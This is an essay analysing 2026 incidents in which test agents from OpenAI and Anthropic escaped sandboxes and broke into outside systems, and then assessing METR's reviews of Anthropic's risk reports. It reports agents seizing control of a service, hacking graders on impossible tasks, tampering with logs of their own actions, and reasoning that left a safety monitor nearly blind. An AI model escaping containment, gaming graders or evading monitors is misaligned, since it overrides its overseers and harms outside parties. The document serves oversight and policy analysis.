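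Opus 4.7 was easier to stop. It identified the company as real but acted as if it had permission. It took some action against the company's site in about 69% of replays, though most of those actions only read data. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to about 23%, and a firmer note from the operator reduced it to zero. A sentence in the original prompt about which systems were in scope might have prevented the incident, so the engineering explanation fits this case well.

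Anthropic ran these experiments on its own models, used AI graders for much of the scoring, and started the replays partway through transcripts in which the model was already misbehaving. Still, the result is more credible because it contradicted the company's earlier, more reassuring account.

The cases in which models stopped by themselves are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem. When Anthropic replayed the moment when its research model recognised a real company, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. It might have stopped later in the others, but its restraint in the original run may have been luck, and the same could be true of Gemini.

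### Would a better sandbox have been enough?

Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos calls the OpenAI breach more a story about containment than about an attacker. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that the basics of cybersecurity still decide the outcome. The commentary *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* takes the opposite view and complains that OpenAI wrongly treats the problem as mostly ordinary.

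McKerchar is right about prevention in the case of Anthropic's four incidents. Anthropic itself believes they would not have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended.

The months before the Hugging Face attack also show a good deal of carelessness. OpenAI gives this sequence:

- In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes through the shared software service. By May 26 some had reached the internet, and around then an internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden access.
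- On June 26, agents took administrator control of the service. An alert the next day led responders to the ExploitGym test, but the staff on call decided that they didn't need to stop it.
- On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the service. Responders discovered the takeover on July 5, repaired the flaw and wiped the agents' access.
- On July 7, OpenAI resumed its cyber tests. By the next day agents had escaped through a different flaw.

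A competent team could have acted on the May and June warnings, as Huang and LeCun would say. The last step is harder to blame on carelessness alone, because OpenAI had just found and closed one security hole, and the agents took about a day to find another that neither OpenAI nor the software's developer knew about.

Running many agents makes this kind of escape likely. Suppose a single agent has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of a sandbox. If 20,000 agents try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 86%. If they can also share what they learn, one success lets the rest escape too. Engineers can lower these odds by adding several independent barriers, but how many agents try to escape depends on their inclinations.

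Some tests have no sandbox to improve. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an AISI test in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The testers had given it internet access on purpose, as customers often do with their agents.

Customers' agents normally run with protections that the labs had switched off for these tests. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the software and instructions used in its products reduced its models' tendency to attack outside systems during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. Anthropic calculated that the filters on its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Both results suggest ordinary customers are much less likely to see this behaviour.

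But misaligned reasoning can also weaken a safeguard. Anthropic uses a separate AI monitor to review transcripts for sabotage and recklessness. When Anthropic tested the monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about half. The model's good behaviour and the monitor may therefore fail for the same reason, even if a lab counts them as separate protections.

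### How bad engineering can produce misaligned agents

The two explanations are compatible, and the best evidence suggests that one partly caused the other. Many ExploitGym tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw couldn't be used to break into the program. OpenAI found 198 of the 898 tasks that no model had ever solved. These tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

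Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. According to METR, they soon worked out how to produce the correct answers, but believed that a grader would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had got improperly. Most of the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face did so at least partly to learn how this grader worked. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without breaking into the company.

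The models had probably learned some of these habits in training. OpenAI had sometimes given them faulty tasks in training as well, and had unknowingly rewarded them when they finished one by breaking into parts of the system they were not supposed to touch. In a training run that contributed to the research model, the rate of such probing rose over time.

Anthropic made a more deliberate choice. It trained two versions of Mythos 5, only one of which was given impossible tasks and rewarded for giving up honestly. It released the other, which did slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. Anthropic now considers leaving out those exercises a mistake. The choice supports Benton's argument that competing companies underinvest in safety, although Anthropic says it also had weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy.

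Another experiment supports the link with training. Anthropic built a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack and tested nine models in it. The eight ordinary models never attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat attacked in 38% of runs.

These findings support Huang, who counted alignment among the engineering problems, more than LeCun, since better training tasks are an engineering remedy. But engineers do not yet know how to fix the problem completely. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. In simulated exercises designed to provoke bad behaviour, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so in 31% and 33%. Those rates may overstate the danger, since the newer models acted harmfully only when they correctly described the setting as fake.

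METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so the account of OpenAI's training comes only from OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like investigators to go further and retrain models without certain parts of the data. If a model trained without the faulty tasks no longer tried to escape, that would be strong evidence that those tasks had caused the behaviour.

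### What the protocols covered

The failures happened during testing, when labs are supposed to find dangers before anyone gets hurt. Safety researchers rightly want labs to test models at full strength, but an agent tested that way can do more harm if it escapes.

The published frameworks were poorly designed for escapes from test environments. In July OpenAI had not placed any model at the Critical threshold, so its rule requiring safeguards during development did not apply. Its rule on misalignment in models used widely inside the company probably did not apply either, because only a few staff used the research model. A rule based on the number of users will not cover a model that has few users but runs as thousands of copies at once.

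Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, and the company relied on an outside firm to isolate its tests. It set requirements for such firms only after the incidents, and they must now meet them before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Anthropic admits that its alignment audits before release also failed to detect misalignment this severe, partly because it had never tried a hacking exercise that had mixed signs of being real and could not be solved within its bounds. It has since added such an exercise but expects that other gaps remain.

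### Who had to be told

OpenAI made a public disclosure a day after it connected its agents to the attack, but about eight weeks after its staff first saw agents on the internet without permission. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January and went undiscovered until August. Google confirmed its break-ins about four months after they happened and more than seven weeks after Irregular says it told the labs.

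The law probably did little to speed this up. California's SB 53 gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, but it also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's case might qualify, since some agents tampered with the records of their own actions. However, METR found that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated grader, and every part of the definition is open to legal dispute. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so they probably don't qualify.

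The European Union's code of practice is stricter. It calls for a company to file a first report within five days of learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, but the company still decides what counts as serious.

A simpler rule would require a report whenever a model enters an outside system without permission, whether or not anyone is harmed. It would have covered every break-in described here, as well as an episode on May 26, when OpenAI's agents used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the later attack, but a report at the time would have given Hugging Face more than six weeks' warning that agents were escaping and using its users' accounts.

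## Whether outsiders can check a lab's safety claims

If labs had to report break-ins, the public would learn about harm that had already happened, but labs' claims about possible future harm are harder to check. In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe caused by misaligned models as "low". Its February rating was "very low", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anyone who wants to know whether "low" is right has to trust Anthropic or an outsider it has given access, usually METR.

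METR had already reviewed part of the February report. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but found that Anthropic's evidence did not establish this. The company had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse to show much, and it had counted a missing answer as a no. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because its own tests supported it and because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in a key field.

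### The October review of misalignment

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is METR's assessment of the August report's argument about misalignment. METR worked only from the internal version, which contains material that Anthropic cut from the public one, and calls its review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but redacted nothing. After Anthropic commented, METR made small changes to the wording and method but kept all its conclusions.

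A lab's veto over publication matters even when the lab doesn't use it. METR can tell readers that Anthropic cut nothing from a published review, but if a lab vetoed a review, readers might never learn that it existed.

METR agreed that the risk was low as of July 15, the last date the report covers. But it thought this was mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. Labs keep making their models more capable, so this limit will eventually stop keeping the risk low. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

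*アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, explains METR's reasons. Anthropic had used a benchmark to measure covert capabilities, meaning a model's ability to do harm without being caught. METR thought the benchmark was a poor guide to whether a model could evade the monitors that watch internal use, because it missed tactics such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action is legitimate. Later incidents involved such tactics. Anthropic had also argued that it was unlikely to have overlooked severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Some of the incidents were cases of this kind, so METR doubted the whole argument that such cases are rare.

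The internal report also gave examples of worrying behaviour by models and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. After reading them, METR thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that two of the ways a model might sabotage safety research were riskier. It recommended that Anthropic publish four of the withheld items, have people attack the whole monitoring system to find its gaps, and add to its list of dangers the possibility that AI could corrupt the company's own decisions about safety.

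### The November review of research speed

METR had much more information for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that between August 12 and October 29 Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews with researchers. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself. Anthropic could also redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose the redactions and whether a finding depended on the redacted material.

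METR again agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", which is a doubling in the speed of AI progress for reasons that plausibly include automated research.

In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement matched its central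 estimate but made the answer look more certain than it was, and only someone who had read both versions could know that.

METR could publish only part of the evidence for its own estimate, mainly a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In the main analysis, the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is one sixtieth of that range, so the index can't show whether Anthropic was above or below 2.

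Most of the team still judged that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, although 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. They attributed roughly 80% of the increase to AI but called that estimate subjective. On those figures, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before.

This rough estimate matters a great deal because Anthropic's policy can require a full outside review only after a model crosses the threshold. In its IPO filing, the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra thinks it already has (Cotra 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). She works at METR but took no part in the study and read only the public version.

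In that version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review. The company said it had cut confidential details that rival developers could use to speed up their own work. Sam McCandlish, its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

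Anthropic has a decent reason for withholding evidence. If the evidence would help other labs go faster, publishing it would speed up the race the company says it wants to slow. But secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial lead, and Anthropic decides what to cut. Someone who doesn't compete with the company could read the full report without passing it to rivals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, credits Anthropic for allowing the study and suggests that Congress demand the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

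### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Outside evaluators more often test a model shortly before its release, through the same kind of connection that customers use. In June METR (2026) gave 38 of its hardest software tasks to Mythos 5, hoping to set an upper limit on the model's abilities, but it could not do so because it had too few hard tasks. METR still thought the model's advance was roughly on trend, partly because of a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic. In November Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

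The company can also influence the published result. METR (2026) evaluated Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement and drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR approved the final version.

Alan Chan and Sam Manning of GovAI think these tests may also miss how the labs use their models. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports on a briefing they gave in Washington on September 29. Chan said that models inside the labs "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought that running models with "cyber safeguards off" was potentially a factor in some of the year's incidents, but named none of them. He said the incidents suggested that the evaluations labs publish before release may not represent where the models have been used.

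The labs have a good reason to turn safeguards off during tests, which otherwise couldn't show the most a model can do. That doesn't justify leaving them off when staff use a model for ordinary work, where Chan's criticism is strongest.

Anthropic disclosed a related gap in its August report. The Next Web reports that the company first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but for eleven months it did not run the filters on its contractors' 133 million chats. Outsiders learned of the gap from Anthropic's disclosure, and no test of the public product would have revealed it.

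### The embedded evaluators

An evaluator inside the company could look for such gaps directly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving a METR team employee-like access. According to 春夏冬, the team has six people, who have company hardware, a place to work and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. They can see how the company trains its models and whether its safeguards work. Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the team as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk.

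The evaluators are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged material or, normally, the models' architecture. Anthropic argues that the evaluators might accidentally leak the architecture because they also work with other labs, and that the architecture usually has little bearing on risk. The team is kept separate from the rest of METR, including researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

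Anthropic has three levels of access for outside evaluators. At the lowest level, Anthropic chooses what an evaluator sees and must approve anything the evaluator publishes. At the middle level, the evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can demand that the evaluator remove certain kinds of information, but the evaluator may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR has the highest level, which combines these publication rights with access similar to an employee's.

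These terms are better than those for the October review, when Anthropic could veto what METR published, and the November review, when it could redact anything non-public. But Anthropic still has the final say on whether a passage falls into a protected category. If it used that power to hide an embarrassing finding, METR could object in public but not reveal what the finding was.

Two other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, reviewed the biological and chemical section of the February report. It received the unedited text and 110 pages of further material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 questions over two months. Anthropic could veto that review too. SecureBio agreed that Opus 4.6 added a very small but not negligible risk of catastrophe from known weapons, and a low but quite uncertain risk from new ones. It is now reviewing the same section of the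 August report.

The other evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly. Under Anthropic's own definition of independence, evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate. Accenture is big enough not to need one client's money, but so was Arthur Andersen, which Karpf cites as a warning. Anthropic says the money should eventually come from a fund with several contributors or from government, but that neither source exists yet.

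OpenAI's embedded pilot involves METR and three other organisations. In October, METR also reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, had spent three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. Google and Meta have given METR access on a smaller scale. Both companies joined Anthropic and OpenAI in a pilot study of the risks from agents that labs use internally, which METR describes in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

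### Gyges's case against METR

Four days after Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, the newsletter writer SE Gyges argued that METR is not a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, has too few people and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away (*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026).

The case against METR's independence starts with METR's own admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would generally have a conflict of interest.

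METR takes no cash from labs but accepts free use of their models, which Gyges values in the millions of dollars. Gyges also describes indirect financial ties between METR and Anthropic. The main investors behind Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI nonprofits, also hold stakes in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic, led the rewrite of its policy and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR recently received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits to having no proof.

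METR's record is the best reply to the concern that evaluators want to please the labs. An evaluator that wanted to please Anthropic would not have called the company's report far from adequate, or suggested that the company had crossed a threshold it said it had not. But in the May, October and November reviews, METR agreed that the overall risk was low or very low. That may well have been correct, but it means nobody has seen what METR would do if it concluded that a valuable model was too dangerous to use, or what Anthropic would then do to METR.

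The free model access is hard to avoid, because METR can't test a model without running it. The other money matters more. METR announced in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which makes the $10 million less important. This resolves Gyges's complaint only if the new donors have no stake in Anthropic.

Gyges notes that METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands. A few people can still find serious faults. In March, after three weeks of trying, one METR employee found several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. But showing that no serious faults remain takes far more work.

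More staff would help less than Gyges implies, because a lab produces too many records for people to read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of 481 million transcripts, which flagged 9.2 million for closer review. At 100 transcripts per person each working day, six people would need about 60 years to read the flagged ones, and sixty people would need about six years. Anthropic had Claude review those transcripts instead, and METR used an OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack. Chan called the AI tools used in that investigation "super, super unreliable". Newer models are also becoming harder to monitor.

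An outside evaluation can also help before the evaluator has read anything, because it gives the lab a reason to check its own records carefully. Anthropic found its fourth break-in only while gathering records for METR.

Gyges is right that METR has no authority over Anthropic. METR can inspect and publish, but it can't give orders, and it has access only because Anthropic agreed. Expelling METR would hurt the company, since METR could publicize the expulsion and investors would want to know the reason. That threat protects METR well while its findings are tolerable, but less well if a finding would hurt Anthropic more than the scandal of expelling METR.

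### METR compared with an auditor and a bank supervisor

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, a comparison Gyges calls a malicious lie. The table also includes the auditor of a listed company, the other comparison Gyges makes.

| | METR at Anthropic | Auditor of a listed US company | US bank supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses it | Anthropic | A committee of the company's directors | The law |
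| Who pays | Donors; labs provide free use of models | The company | The government, or fees that banks must pay |
| Conflicts of interest | METR discloses its ties | Legal rules on independence | Government ethics rules |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, with exceptions | What it needs to form an opinion | A legal right to the bank's records |
| Standard applied | No agreed standard for how much risk is acceptable | Accounting rules | Banking law and capital rules |
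| What the public sees | METR's analysis, minus redactions | A short formal opinion | Very little, because examination reports are confidential |
| Power | Publicity | Can refuse to approve accounts that the company must file | Can issue orders and fines |

The comparison with a bank supervisor is reasonable as a description of METR's access. Anthropic explains that banks know more about their own risks than outsiders do, so supervisors place examiners inside the largest ones to notice trouble early. METR's team is inside the lab for the same reason. But supervisors matter because of their legal power, as Karpf objected, and METR has none. Amodei was wrong to suggest the comparison without making that difference clear, though Gyges offers no evidence that Amodei meant to sabotage regulation.

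METR is better than an auditor in one respect, because it takes no cash from the company it examines. It also publishes far more than a bank supervisor, which doesn't need to publish because it can privately force a bank to act. METR's only power is publicity, so every redaction reduces that power.

Financial auditors, like METR, cannot fine companies, but companies take auditors' opinions seriously because the law requires listed companies to file audited accounts. A legislature could give evaluators similar influence by requiring an independent opinion before a lab uses or releases a new frontier model. It would also need to define who counts as independent, and METR might not meet a strict definition. The European Commission already has legal powers over the labs, so it could act on a finding that METR could only publish.

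### Is there anything to audit?

Even an independent evaluator with legal powers would need a standard to apply. An accountant can check a company's claim to have $10 billion in the bank by asking the bank, but nobody has a comparable way to check a lab's claim that the risk of catastrophe is low. The claim has no number attached, and two competent reviewers could disagree about it without either making a mistake.

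In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) thinks talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to tell whether training has taught the models to game them. Nobody can confidently limit the risk even for the next few months, because AI might suddenly start improving itself much faster. She adds that the labs' claims are too general to confirm or refute, and that no lab makes public claims about all the important questions.

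Cotra therefore wants evaluators to behave more like scientists than auditors. They would form hypotheses about the risk, devise tests and publish as much of the evidence as possible. Labs could then copy safety methods from one another, which is hard when the work is kept private. Scientists outside the industry, who would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less than the labs from speed, could help decide the safety standards. Readers could also judge the evaluators, making it harder for a lab to get away with hiring a friendly one.

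Her last point is a partial answer to Gyges, because an evaluator's romantic relationships and funding matter less if other scientists can see the evidence and reach their own conclusions. Cotra thinks METR's report on the Hugging Face attack came close to this ideal, although METR did not publish the prompts or code it used. The November study of Anthropic fell well short, because readers could not see most of the best evidence.

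EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, thinks expertise and repeatable tests matter in evaluation, as well as access. If two teams run the same test on the same model and get the same result, their friendships and funding matter less. Hugging Face has an interest in the question, since it is discussing evaluation work with Anthropic.

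Cotra's objection is strong for claims about risk but weaker for claims about conduct. An evaluator with access to the records could already establish whether a lab ran its filters on every conversation, or whether Anthropic waited 14 days before using a new model for research. The evaluator could also establish whether staff had asked for more time and been refused, which Benton's account left open. Cotra considers such checks valuable. They would show whether a lab had kept its promises, but a lab that kept them all could still build something dangerous.

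While the science is this weak, whether a lab can use a model depends largely on who has the burden of proof. METR agreed that the risk was low in July, but it did not think Anthropic's report could confidently rule out misalignment, and it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold for research speed. That report would not have been enough if Anthropic had to prove its models safe before using them. METR's findings would also not have been enough to block a model under a law like the one Anthropic drafted in October, which would require the government to show a foreseeable and imminent risk.
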